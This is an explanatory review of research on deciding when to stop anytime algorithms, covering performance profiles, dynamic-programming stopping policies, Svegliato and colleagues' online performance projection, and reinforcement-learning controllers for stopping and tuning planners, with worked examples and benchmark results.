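# Deciding when to stop thinking: Justin Svegliato's work on controlling anytime algorithms

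## What is the stopping problem, and how was it solved before 2018?

An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever it is interrupted, and the answer tends to improve with more time. In a simple case, a small wheeled robot has to plan a path across an office where boxes stand between it and its goal. An early path may squeeze between the boxes. If the planner keeps running, it finds paths with a lower probability of collision, but the robot sets off later. The stopping problem is to choose when the robot should stop planning and drive. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) gave this task to a real robot in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*.

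Such a machine runs two processes side by side. At the object level, the planner works on the path, while at the meta level, a second process monitors and controls the planner. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to allocate computation, and meta-level control refers to the decisions made during a run (continue, stop, change a setting). Many systems have no meta level. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) observe that designers usually fix the planning time themselves, based on what they know about the robot and the problems it will face.

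Justin Svegliato worked on meta-level control at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, which he wrote with Wray and other colleagues, covers another of his research topics, how autonomous systems can recover from situations that their models leave out. Shlomo Zilberstein, at the same university, had published on anytime algorithms since the early 1990s and co-authored the method that the newer work was meant to replace.

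Thomas Dean coined the term "anytime algorithm" in the late 1980s while working on planning under time pressure, according to Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*. Many familiar procedures are anytime algorithms. Each further term of a Taylor series improves the approximation, and each further sample in a Monte Carlo simulation does so on average. Other procedures, which Zilberstein calls contract algorithms, also trade time for quality, but their running time must be set in advance, and they may produce no useful result if stopped early. Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time for each run, makes it interruptible, because the result of the last finished run is always available. If the runs take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time, an interruption just before the end of the fourth comes after almost 15 units,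 when the longest finished run took 4. The ratio of total time to the longest finished run stays below 4 however long the process goes on, and no other schedule on a single processor has a better worst case, as Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003) explain in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, a conference tutorial.

### The worth of a late answer

Deciding when to stop requires weighing the quality of an answer against the time taken to produce it on a common scale. Solution quality, q, is a score for the current answer. In route-finding problems, it is often a lower bound on the length of any route divided by the length of the current route, so a score near 1 means the route can't be made much shorter. The time-dependent utility, U(q, t), is the value of an answer of quality q delivered at time t. For example, the same route is worth more after a second than after an hour.

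Often the two influences come apart, and then

U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t).

Here U_I is the intrinsic value, the worth of the answer regardless of how long it took to compute, and U_C is the cost of time. Researchers call such a function time-separable, a property that Svegliato and colleagues state using terms from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's theory of metareasoning. The property does not hold for every problem. Budd and colleagues describe a robot crossing a radioactive site, where the cost of time depends on the robot's location as well as the time elapsed, because a second of planning has a higher cost in a contaminated area than in a clean one.

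For their experiments, Svegliato and colleagues followed earlier work and used the function

U(q, t) = αq − e^(βt).

The rate α sets the value of a unit of quality. The rate β sets how fast the penalty for lateness grows, and because the penalty is exponential, each second adds more to it than the one before. The rates were chosen with some care, because if β is very high, the right decision is always to stop at once, and if it is very low, the algorithm should always run to the end. Neither case would test a controller.

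The invented run below has α = 100 and β = 0.5, with time in seconds.

| Time t | Quality q | Intrinsic value 100q | Cost of time e^(0.5t) | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 65 | 2.7 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 66 | 4.5 | 61.5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 80 | 7.4 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 86 | 12.2 | **73.8** |
| 6 | 0.89 | 89 | 20.1 | 68.9 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 90 | 33.1 | 56.9 |

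The best stopping point is second 5. Quality keeps rising after that, but not by enough to make up for the delay. With β at 1, the best stopping point is second 2. With α at 300 and β back at 0.5, it is second 6.

### The value of computation

The table shows the whole column of utilities, but a controller in the middle of a run has only the rows so far. It therefore has to estimate the value of computation, which is the expected gain in utility from computing further instead of acting now. It should let the algorithm continue while this value is positive and stop it otherwise.

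Looking only one step ahead takes the least computation. This myopic rule compares the current utility with the expected utility after one more interval. Zilberstein proved that the rule is optimal, in the limit of very short intervals, if intrinsic value rises with diminishing returns and the cost of time rises at a rate that never decreases. Under these conditions, if the next interval would add less value than cost, every later interval would add no more value and no less cost, so continuing cannot help.

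The run in the table violates the first condition. Between seconds 2 and 3 the planner makes almost no progress, and utility dips from 62.3 to 61.5. A controller that looks one second ahead therefore stops at second 2, even if its forecast for second 3 is perfect, and misses the 11.5 points it would have gained by running for three more seconds. Such plateaus are common because many algorithms improve in jumps.

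To avoid the trap, a controller must work out the value of one more second given everything it might do afterwards. That value depends on the quality after that second, whether the controller then stops or continues, the quality after the next one, and so on to the last step. If quality could move freely among six levels over eleven steps, there would be more than 360 million histories to weigh. Svegliato and colleagues say the exact calculation is often intractable, and practical controllers use an estimate instead.

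### Fixed allocation and monitoring

Fixed allocation, the earlier of two general approaches, sets the running time before the algorithm starts. Greenwald and Zilberstein work through an example in which quality grows as 1 − e^(−0.2t) and each unit of time subtracts 0.02 from the value. The net value is highest when the growth rate of quality has fallen to 0.02 per unit of time, so 0.2e^(−0.2t) = 0.02. This gives t = 5 ln 10, or about 11.5, and a net value of 0.67. The system computes for 11.5 units and then acts, whatever happens during the run.

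Fixed allocation, which sets the stopping point before the run, is optimal if the quality curve is certain and the value of any future answer is predictable. Nothing unexpected can then happen during the run, so there is never a reason to change the plan. Zilberstein calls the proof "rather trivial". In practice, the algorithm may progress faster or slower than usual, and the world may change while it works, as it does in an intensive care unit or on a stock exchange. The other approach, monitoring, checks the run from time to time and revises the stopping point. It does better than fixed allocation when performance varies a good deal from run to run. The methods discussed here from 2001 onwards mostly assume that the effect of delay on an answer's value is known, and treat only the algorithm's progress as uncertain.

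Both approaches traditionally relied on a performance profile, a statistical model of how quality grows with time, built beforehand from many solved instances. The simplest profile is a single curve of average quality. This is enough to pick a fixed running time, but the average can mislead. Greenwald and Zilberstein give the example of routes with the same expected length but different chances of completing the journey before a hard deadline. If arriving late is a serious problem, those chances matter, and the average doesn't show them. Monitoring needs a dynamic profile, which gives the probability of each possible next quality given the current quality.

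### Hansen and Zilberstein's method

Eric Hansen and Zilberstein turned the dynamic profile into a complete stopping policy. They published the journal version, *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms*, in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2001, and their policy was still the leading method in 2018. Nearly all of the work it requires is done before the system starts on a real problem.

The first step is to collect runs of the algorithm. One test problem was the travelling salesman problem, here finding the shortest round trip through twelve cities. The anytime algorithm started with an initial tour and repeatedly exchanged pairs of links whenever this shortened the trip. Hansen and Zilberstein generated a thousand random instances, solved them with the algorithm, and recorded how solution quality changed during each run.

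Next they sorted the records into a handful of quality levels and a series of time steps. For each pair of levels, they could then count how often a run at the first level was at the second one step later. The resulting fractions estimate the transition probabilities Pr(q′ | q, t), the chance that a run with quality q at time t has quality q′ one step later. These estimates assume the Markov property, which means that the probability of the next quality depends only on the current quality and time.

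Dynamic programming does the rest. Let V(q, t) be the expected utility of a run that stands at quality q at time t, if the controller decides as well as possible from there on. Then

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, t) · V(q′, t + Δt) },

where the sum runs over all quality levels q′ and Δt is one time step. The first term is the worth of stopping now. The second is the expected worth of continuing, with every later decision already folded into V. At the last permitted step the controller has to stop, so V equals U there. The computation starts from those values and works backwards one step at a time, a procedure that Carlin and Zilberstein (2011) spell out in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, where they adapt the method to several cooperating agents.

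A plateau in quality illustrates the recursion. This example uses the table's utility function and treats second 4 as the last step. According to the profile, a run with quality 0.65 at second 2 is certain to have the same quality at second 3, and then has an even chance of rising to 0.85 or staying at 0.65. These two outcomes are worth 77.6 and 57.6 at second 4, an average of 67.6. Stopping at second 3 would yield 60.5, so the controller should continue, and V(0.65, 3) is 67.6. Stopping at second 2 would yield 62.3, which is also less than 67.6, so the controller continues there too. The myopic rule would stop at second 2 because it compares 62.3 only with the 60.5 from stopping at second 3.

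The Markov property makes this practical. All runs that reach the same quality at the same time share one value, regardless of their earlier steps, so a grid with one cell for each combination of quality level and time step replaces the millions of histories. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. During a run, the controller just looks up the cell for the current quality and time.

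Hansen and Zilberstein also accounted for the fact that checking quality can take time. In that version, each cell specifies how long to run and whether to check again afterwards or stop without checking. Greenwald and Zilberstein reproduce a policy for the travelling salesman problem with six quality levels and eleven time steps. The controller first runs the algorithm for five steps, then checks the tour's quality. If the tour is in the top level, the controller stops. If it is in either of the next two levels, the controller runs one more step before checking again, and in the level below those it runs three. If the tour is still in the bottom level, the controller runs all six remaining steps without another check, presumably because no likely result would change the decision.

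The policy is optimal only in the sense that no other rule based solely on quality and time has a higher expected utility, provided that the profile's transition probabilities are right and the Markov property holds. Expected utility is an average over many runs, so the policy may still stop too early or too late on a single run.

### What the profiles cost

In 2018 Svegliato and colleagues described the drawbacks of building a profile in advance. It often requires more than a thousand solved instances, which can take days or weeks to compute for complex problems. The algorithm has to run to completion on each instance, which may be infeasible for intractable problems, even though these are the problems for which people want anytime algorithms. Any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system means compiling the profile again. Greenwald and Zilberstein had made part of this complaint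 fifteen years earlier. They wrote "too much simulation needed" beside the thousand twelve-city tours and added that there was no theory of how to generalize from one set of instances to another.

A manufacturer that runs one planner on one kind of robot for years could perhaps accept the work of compiling a profile, because it does that work only once. The remaining objections are harder to answer because they concern the profile's accuracy. Its builders must draw the training instances from the distribution they expect, which may differ from the one the system encounters. Sorting quality and time into a few bins loses information. A profile compiled on an idle processor poorly predicts performance on a busy one. Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein (2020) add in *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms* that the algorithm's settings must stay the same across every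 instance, which rules out tuning them to the problem at hand.

Even a profile free of all these faults is an average over many instances, and the controller handles only one. Suppose that the planner finds its big improvement at second 2 on half of all office maps and at second 6 on the other half. The average curve then climbs in two moderate steps, but no single run has that shape. A dynamic profile does better because it accounts for the quality reached so far, but it still treats two runs in the same cell as identical, even if one has just jumped in quality and the other has been stuck for several seconds. The controller could tell them apart from the record of each run. Svegliato and colleagues proposed using this record, without a profile, to forecast the rest of the run.

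## How can a system predict its own progress and decide when to stop?

Svegliato and colleagues call the list of quality readings taken at fixed intervals during a run the performance history. They use it to compute a performance projection, a forecast of the quality at every later check up to a final time T, the longest the system would spend.

At each check, the meta-level process adds the quality of the planner's current answer to the history, computes a new projection and tests a stopping condition. If the condition holds, the process interrupts the planner and returns the current answer. Otherwise, it waits one interval and checks again. Each projection uses a longer history than the last, so later checks can correct an early mistake.

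### Fitting the curve

Any procedure that turns a history into a projection would work in this loop. Svegliato and colleagues mention neural networks and regression trees as richer options, but these would have to learn during the run, or the need for training instances would return. They chose a curve with three adjustable numbers:

f(x) = θ₁ · g(x + θ₂) + θ₃.

Here x is time and g is either the arctangent or the logarithm. θ₁ stretches the curve vertically, θ₂ shifts it along the time axis, and θ₃ shifts it up or down. Nonlinear least squares fits these parameters by minimizing the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the readings. This takes a few lines of code with SciPy, a free Python library. The controller then uses the fitted curve to project the qualities.

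The choice of g builds in an assumption that returns eventually diminish, as they do for most anytime algorithms. A logarithm rises more and more slowly but without limit, so a projection far ahead can exceed the highest possible quality. An arctangent follows an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until x = −θ₂, then slows and levels off towards a fixed limit. Svegliato and colleagues used the arctangent for their benchmark problems and the logarithm for robot path planning, where the arctangent gave similar results.

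### Two stopping conditions

Let q be the quality at the current time t, and let p(t′) be the projected quality at a later time t′. The myopic projected value of computation compares the present with the next check:

MPVC = U(p(t + Δt), t + Δt) − U(q, t).

The nonmyopic version compares the present with the best moment anywhere in the projection:

NPVC = max over t′ of U(p(t′), t′) − U(q, t).

Both versions of the controller let the planner continue while the value is positive. The nonmyopic controller repeats the comparison at the next check with a new projection, so it isn't committed to the best stopping time it has found.

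In the invented example below, α = 100 and β = 0.3, and the planner has reached a quality of 0.70 at second 4.

| Time t | Quality q | Cost of time e^(0.3t) | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (now) | 0.70 | 3.3 | 66.7 |
| 5 (projected) | 0.70 | 4.5 | 65.5 |
| 6 (projected) | 0.80 | 6.0 | **74.0** |
| 7 (projected) | 0.82 | 8.2 | 73.8 |

The MPVC is 65.5 − 66.7 = −1.2, so the myopic controller stops. The NPVC is 74.0 − 66.7 = 7.3, so the nonmyopic controller continues.

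Both conditions treat the projection as certain, whereas Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic programming averages over the possible next qualities. Treating it as certain means the nonmyopic condition can be tested in one pass over the remaining checks, but it leaves out the benefit of reacting to new information. Suppose that the utility is 60 now and will be 59 in one second, when it will become clear whether the planner is about to find a much better path. There is a 20 percent chance that it is, in which case the utility a second later will be 75. Otherwise it will be 55. The average after two seconds is 59, so a controller using the nonmyopic condition would stop now. A controller that waited one second and then stopped only if the news was bad would average 62.2.

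### When the two conditions disagree

A fitted logarithm cannot produce the forecast in the table, because a logarithm has no flat stretch followed by a rise. An arctangent could come close only where its slow beginning turns into its steep middle. For most fitted curves, the two conditions should agree almost all the time. Svegliato and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their definitions.

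If the fitted curve is concave from the present onwards, each step adds no more quality than the one before. When the cost of time is also exponential, the utility along the curve, h(x) = αf(x) − e^(βx), meets Zilberstein's requirements for the myopic rule. The myopic and nonmyopic conditions then always lead to the same decision when measured along the curve.

The controller, however, takes the present utility from the actual reading, which may lie off the curve. Let r = q − f(t) be the gap between them. Then

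MPVC = h(t + Δt) − h(t) − αr,

NPVC = max h(t′) − h(t) − αr.

If the reading lies above the curve, αr can cancel the small gain from one step but not the whole gain still to come. Suppose the utility along the curve is 66.0 now, 66.2 at the next check and 70.0 at its peak, and the reading is 0.005 above the curve. With α = 100, the present answer is worth 66.5. The MPVC is then −0.3 and the NPVC is 3.5, so a fitting error of only 0.005 makes the myopic controller stop too soon. A reading below the curve can't make the two conditions disagree in this way.

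Checking more often makes the problem worse, because a shorter interval reduces the gain from each step but doesn't necessarily reduce the fitting error. Planners that improve in jumps regularly produce such errors, since the reading just after a jump tends to lie above a smooth curve fitted to all the readings. The only other source of disagreement is an S-shaped fitted curve whose steep part is still ahead. Plateaus in the planner's real performance, which Svegliato and colleagues give as the reason the myopic rule stops early, can affect the decision only through the readings and the curve fitted to them.

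### The benchmark results

The 2018 experiments compared both versions with two monitors by Hansen and Zilberstein that used performance profiles. One monitor was myopic, and the other followed the policy from dynamic programming. Each result is an average over 50 instances, and all the controllers checked the run about every tenth of a second.

The travelling salesman problems had 50 to 90 cities. The anytime algorithm was the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, which starts with some tour and repeatedly replaces parts of it with shorter ones. Quality was the length of the minimum spanning tree (the shortest network that connects all the cities) divided by the length of the tour. The table gives the utility loss, the percentage by which the utility obtained fell short of the best obtainable on that run.

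| Cities | Nonmyopic, projection | Nonmyopic, profile | Myopic, projection | Myopic, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.14 | 1.81 | 14.34 | 33.83 |
| 60 | 1.64 | 3.63 | 19.87 | 46.50 |
| 70 | 1.25 | 2.53 | 29.22 | 54.40 |
| 80 | 1.41 | 2.04 | 35.49 | 57.47 |
| 90 | 1.39 | 3.65 | 37.43 | 55.58 |

Projection did best in every comparison, but among the nonmyopic controllers its lead was only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Looking further ahead made a much bigger difference, cutting the loss by 13 to 36 points for projection and by 32 to 55 points for the profile-based monitors. The stronger reason to use projection on these problems is that it avoids compiling a profile and a policy, which could take hours even for modest numbers of cities.

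The ranking was the same on the other benchmarks. In the job-shop problems, a genetic algorithm scheduled jobs on machines. In the quadratic assignment problems, simulated annealing assigned facilities to locations to keep the flow between distant facilities low. Svegliato and colleagues reported utility itself for these problems, so higher is better. Nonmyopic projection scored 119.2 against 115.6 on job-shop problems of size 20, and 102.6 against 95.6 at size 40. On quadratic assignment problems it scored 165.6 against 162.8 at size 100, and 164.8 against 162.8 at size 200.

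Svegliato and colleagues also measured the prediction error on the travelling salesman problems, defined as the largest difference between the current projection and the algorithm's true performance. It started below 21 percent and ended below 7 percent at every problem size. Part of this drop is expected, because there is less left to predict late in a run. An error of 20 percent near the start also does little harm if the controller still correctly decides to continue. Accuracy matters more near the best stopping point, but the utility curve is often fairly flat there, so a small mistake in timing makes little difference. In the invented example, stopping at second 7 instead of second 6 lowers utility by only 0.2 points.

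### The robot

The path planner came from *Log-Space Harmonic Function Path Planning*, by Wray, Ruiken and colleagues. The planner computes a harmonic function, whose value at each free point is the average of the values around it, and derives the robot's path from that function. Quality depended only on the probability of hitting an obstacle. In simulation, the robot started from random positions on three maps, one of an office full of boxes and two of coal mines.

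| Map | Nonmyopic, projection | Nonmyopic, profile | Myopic, projection | Myopic, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 88.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 44.1 |
| Mine (S) | 87.9 | 56.0 | 86.7 | 52.9 |
| Mine (L) | 86.7 | 70.8 | 84.6 | 65.8 |

These values are utilities, and the gaps between projection and profile are far larger than on the benchmarks. Even myopic projection beat the nonmyopic policy on every map. The two versions of projection finished within three points of each other, as one would expect when the planner's performance and the logarithm are both concave. When progress is smooth, there is little fitting error to make the two conditions differ.

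Svegliato and colleagues then put the nonmyopic controller on the real robot, an iClebo Kobuki, and gave it the same start and goal in the office under four costs of time. The robot set off early and drove dangerously between the boxes when the cost was high, but planned for longer and went around them when it was low. The path was riskiest with an infinite cost and safest with a cost of zero. This shows that the controller runs on a real machine and responds to urgency as it should. The experiment didn't test whether the controller stopped at the best moment or compare it with other controllers on the robot.

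### How could it beat an optimal policy?

Hansen and Zilberstein had proved their policy optimal, yet it performed worse than fitting a three-parameter curve. Their proof assumes that the performance profile models the algorithm exactly, and Svegliato and colleagues blame the result on inaccuracies in real profiles, such as those caused by coarse bins and changed processor conditions. They attribute the results on the robot maps to large differences between instances. Random starting positions make some journeys much harder than others, and a fitted curve adapts to each journey.

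The proof also does not cover controllers that use the whole history of a run. Such a controller could outperform even a policy with a perfect profile if earlier readings help predict later ones.

The experiments do not separate these causes. A profile with finer bins, or one compiled under exactly the test conditions, might have closed some of the gap. The profile-based method's results vary with the set-up. When Svegliato and colleagues tested it again in 2020 on travelling salesman problems of the same sizes, it lost about 9 to 15 percent, compared with 1.8 to 3.7 percent in 2018. Losses from the two years are therefore not comparable. The 2020 tests did not include the projection method.

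### Sudden jumps

Extrapolation works only if the later part of a run follows the same pattern as the earlier part. *Learning When to Quit* (Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) argues that this condition fails in motion planning when quality is measured by path length, and calls online extrapolation "infeasible" there.

Their example is an L-shaped robot separated from its goal by a wall, with a narrow gap in the middle and a wide passage around one end. The planner, RRT*, grows a tree of randomly sampled movements and reconnects its branches when it finds shortcuts. Random samples seldom land in the gap, so the planner usually finds the long route around the wall first and shortens it gradually. If it later finds a way through the gap, the path suddenly becomes much shorter. The wall prevents small adjustments from turning one route into the other, so the routes belong to different homotopy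 classes. Twenty runs with the same start and goal produced widely varying quality curves.

Before the jump, the readings flatten out as the planner makes small improvements to the detour. A curve fitted to them flattens too, and the controller will soon stop under either projected condition. The readings would look much the same if the wall had no gap. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, support the objection with the same kind of example, and write that quality plots from real algorithms "rarely show smoothly diminishing returns". They also point to planners that have only an estimate of their current solution's quality. These estimates would be less reliable points for fitting the curve.

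A system can learn from past runs how often jumps occur and when, which the current readings don't show. Sung and colleagues ran planners on training maps long enough to identify the best moment to stop in hindsight. They labelled every step before that moment "continue" and every step from then on "stop", and trained neural networks to predict the labels. One was a recurrent network, which processes the readings in sequence and so can use the whole history.

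Sung and colleagues pooled runs from different maps, so they needed a measure of quality that was comparable across maps, which a curve fitted to a single run does not require. They scored each path against the shortest possible one, whose length a second network estimated from an image of the map. When they used the straight-line distance to the goal instead of this estimate, utility on one set of maps fell from 0.58 to 0.39.

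They trained on 4,500 runs and used the utility wq − (1 − w)t, where quality q and time t both range from 0 to 1 and w is the weight on quality. With RRT* and w = 0.8, the recurrent network scored 0.670. An oracle that always stopped at the best moment scored 0.677, and a fixed stopping time, the average of the best times in training, scored 0.575. The network achieved over 90 percent of the possible improvement over the fixed time. It achieved about 64 percent with PRM* and about 36 percent with Lazy PRM*, planners that search a network of sampled positions instead of a tree. At w = 0.2, where time counts more than quality, the network barely beat the fixed time with RRT*, by 0.074 to 0.072, although the oracle reached 0.096.

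Another of their tests supports the idea behind the 2018 method. They measured how well a statistical model predicted the next quality level from different facts about a run, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The model scored 0.22 using current quality and time, and 0.03 when it also used the latest rate of improvement and the number of steps without any improvement. The history of a run therefore contains information that a profile based only on quality and time leaves out. But the fuller model took more than a day to estimate, compared with 11 seconds for the simple one.

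Sung and colleagues base their case against extrapolation on the shape of the quality curves; they did not run the 2018 predictor. They also describe the earlier work as treating quality as safety, which produces smooth curves. That is true of the robot maps, but the 2018 benchmarks scored tour length, schedule duration and assignment cost, and the Lin–Kernighan heuristic improves a tour by separate exchanges. Nonmyopic projection still lost less than 2 percent there, probably because a tour of 50 or more cities improves through many exchanges, most of which save only a little, so a smooth curve follows the overall trend well enough. In the wall example, most of the improvement comes from one discovery, which a curve fitted beforehand cannot predict.

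## What does reinforcement learning add to stopping and tuning?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which action brings the most reward in each situation. It doesn't need examples of correct actions or a model of how its actions change the situation. A stopping controller can therefore learn from experience, as Sung and colleagues' networks did, without anyone first working out the best stopping time for every training run.

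Svegliato and Zilberstein introduced the idea in a 2018 workshop paper, *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents*, and tested it on one benchmark. Two years later, Svegliato and colleagues developed it into a general method, with a proof and a wider set of experiments.

### Rewards for continuing

The 2020 method treats stopping as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state is the pair (q, t), the current quality and time. The actions are stop and continue. Stopping earns nothing, and continuing for one time step earns the change in utility:

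R = U(q′, t′) − U(q, t).

Hansen and Zilberstein estimated the transition probabilities from a performance profile. The reinforcement learner never estimates these probabilities, so the method is called model-free.

The rewards of a run add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, because every utility in between is added once and subtracted once. In the invented run with U = 100q − e^(0.5t), the rewards for the first five seconds are 49.4, 13.9, −0.8, 11.1 and 1.2. They sum to 74.8, which is the utility at second 5 (73.8) minus the starting utility (−1). The starting utility is the same whatever the controller does, so the policy that collects the most reward also gets the highest final utility.

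Q-learning, one of the two learning rules in the experiments, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose that the learner is at second 2 of the invented run, just before the plateau, and values continuing at 0. It continues and receives −0.8. If it already values continuing from second 3 at 12.3, the bracket comes to 11.5, and with η = 0.1 the estimate rises to 1.15. Similar runs push it further towards 11.5. The myopic rule stops at this point because it considers only the −0.8.

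Because stopping gives no reward, the correct Q-value for continuing is the value of computation. The controller learns this value from experience, without a forecast or a profile. It has to explore to do so, because a controller that always stopped at second 2 would never learn what happens at second 4. At first it picks its action at random 10 percent of the time, and it does so less often as training goes on.

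### What the theorem guarantees

Svegliato and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this decision process stops the algorithm at the optimal time if changes in quality have the Markov property, meaning that they depend on the run's history only through q and t. The condition matters because a policy assigns one action to each state. Like a dynamic profile, it cannot distinguish a run that has just jumped in quality from one that has been stuck at the same level, even if only the first is worth continuing.

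The theorem describes the optimal policy but does not guarantee that a learner will find it. It also gives no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to dynamic programming, which relies on the same condition and two facts about a run. With an exact profile and unlimited training, the two methods would reach equally good policies. Any difference in practice must come from how well each estimates values from limited data.

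### Results against dynamic programming

The experiments used two learning rules, Q-learning, which updates towards the value of the best next action, and SARSA, which updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next. Each rule had a tabular version, which stores a separate value for every combination of quality, time and action, and a Fourier version, which represents the values as a weighted sum of cosine waves over quality and time. The table gives the range of average utility losses, in percent, across problem sizes or maps and both learning rules. Each average covers 100 instances.

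| Problem | Dynamic programming | Learned, tabular | Learned, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, 40–90 cities | 9.0–15.3 | 8.6–26.4 | 2.3–6.8 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 2.5–5.5 | 14.4–18.3 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Quadratic assignment | 4.3–7.1 | 3.4–4.4 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Robot path planning (simulated) | 10.6–12.0 | 3.6–6.7 | 2.3–3.4 |

The Fourier versions had a lower average loss than dynamic programming on all 15 problems, although Q-learning's lead on the smallest job-shop problems was under 0.1 points. The tabular versions lost to dynamic programming in all six job-shop comparisons and in 11 of 12 on travelling salesman problems. On those two benchmarks, then, trial-and-error learning needed the cosines to beat dynamic programming reliably. Tabular methods update each cell separately, and many cells get few visits. With cosines, one reading also adjusts the estimates for similar states.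 Smoothing the performance profile in the same way might have helped dynamic programming, but the experiments did not include such a profile. The tabular versions also beat dynamic programming on quadratic assignment and the robot maps, so smoothing can't fully explain reinforcement learning's advantage.

Svegliato and colleagues present the method as a replacement for offline compilation, but it needs plenty of experience. The learners trained on 5,000 instances, while the profile for dynamic programming came from 2,000. The gap is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, because building the profile requires solving every instance to completion, while a learner can stop early. A learner can also train on real tasks as they arrive, but its first decisions will be bad. The initial policy was equally likely to stop or continue at each check, so only one run in 32 would get past the fifth.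 A robot that learned this way on the job would start by driving along paths it had barely planned. For safety-critical uses, Svegliato and colleagues suggest using the known form of the utility function to design a better initial policy.

The case for learning during use is stronger once a policy exists and conditions change. When the number of cities changed, the Fourier versions adapted in under 1,000 instances, whereas dynamic programming would have needed a new profile and a new policy. The 2018 predictor needs no training, so it would not have had to adapt.

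### Changing the settings during a run

The 2020 paper suggested adding more facts to the state to bring it closer to satisfying the Markov property. Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) did this in *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*. At every check, their controller could also change the planner's hyperparameters, the settings that alter how it works.

Their main example is anytime weighted A*, a search algorithm that builds paths outwards from a starting point. Its open list holds the points, or nodes, that it has reached but not yet explored from. It always explores next from the node with the lowest score

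f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the path to node n, h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and w is a weight of at least 1. Suppose that node A has g = 10 and h = 4, and node B has g = 4 and h = 8. With w = 1, the search picks B, which scores 12 against A's 14. With w = 3, it picks A, which scores 22 against B's 28. A high weight pulls the search towards nodes that look close to the goal, so it usually finds a solution sooner, but often a worse one. The algorithm then keeps searching for better solutions, and the last one is optimal if it has time to finish.

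A weight of 2 may be best for a short search and 1.5 for a longer one. The best weight and the best stopping time depend on each other, so it makes sense for one controller to choose both. At each check, the controller either stops the search or lets it continue and moves the weight one place up or down the list 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5. A new weight reorders the whole open list, so Bhatia and colleagues kept six versions of it, one sorted for each weight. This added less than 1 percent to the running time.

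Besides quality and time, the state includes the current weight, the size of the open list, statistics of the g and h values on it, an upper bound on the current solution's quality, the difficulty of the instance and the load on the processor. A table with a cell for every combination would be far too large, so it is replaced by a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q for every action from the state. The network was small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and was trained on 15,000 generated instances in a few hours. Training now takes place before the system starts on real problems, as compiling a profile does. The optimality result still holds if the larger state has the Markov property, which the extra features make more plausible but do not guarantee.

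The definition of the decision process also includes a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay. The 2020 version had no discounting, on the grounds that an anytime algorithm always ends eventually. With discounting, the intermediate utilities no longer cancel. Suppose that utility will fall by 10 in the next step and rise by 10.3 in the one after. Continuing gains 0.3, but with γ = 0.95 its discounted value is −10 + 0.95 × 10.3, or about −0.2, so the learner stops. Bhatia and colleagues describe the total reward as equal to the final utility, which is exact only without discounting, and their list of training settings gives no value for γ. The effect may have been small, because their runs had at most 20 steps. If γ was 0.99, the last reward would keep 83 percent of its value.

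### Tests of tuning

The A* tests covered four problems, each with 1,000 instances: a 15-tile sliding puzzle, a variant in which moving tile i counts as 1/i of a move, travelling salesman problems, and routes across a large grid with obstacles. Utility was q − (1.25^t − 1), with a prohibitive penalty for missing the one-second deadline. The standard settings were the six fixed weights and a schedule that started at the highest weight and lowered it after each solution.

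One version of the controller tuned the weight but always ran to the deadline. Its average utility was higher than that of the best standard setting on both puzzles and about the same on the other two problems. The best standard setting was the falling schedule on the sliding puzzle and the travelling salesman problems, a weight of 4 on the puzzle variant, and a weight of 5 on the grid. The controller is useful because nobody has to choose a setting by hand for each problem.

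The full version, which could also stop early, had the highest average utility on all four problems. On the sliding puzzle, it matched or beat every standard setting on about 900 of the 1,000 instances, compared with about 850 for tuning alone. But the standard settings always ran to the deadline and so incurred the full time penalty of 0.25, whereas a search that stopped after half a second would incur only 0.12. The full version's extra gain shows that stopping early was worthwhile, but any reasonable stopping rule might have achieved part of it. Comparing the full version with a fixed weight combined with the 2018 predictor or the 2020 learner would have been more informative. Bhatia and colleagues also cite their own earlier paper on changing the weight at random, but they did not test against that method. Such a test would have shown how much the controller gains from choosing its weights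 well rather than just varying them.

For the second application, Bhatia and colleagues returned to RRT*, the motion planner that grows a tree of random samples. The controller could change how far the tree grows with each sample and which part of the map the samples come from. After 1,000 samples, the controller's paths had a mean quality of about 0.73. Standard RRT*, which samples the whole map, reached 0.62 with a large growth setting and 0.59 with a small one. In the illustrated example, the controller first concentrated on the edge of the tree to reach the goal quickly, then on the area around the first path to improve it. The test did not penalize time, so the controller had no reason to stop before the limit, and the result concerns only tuning.

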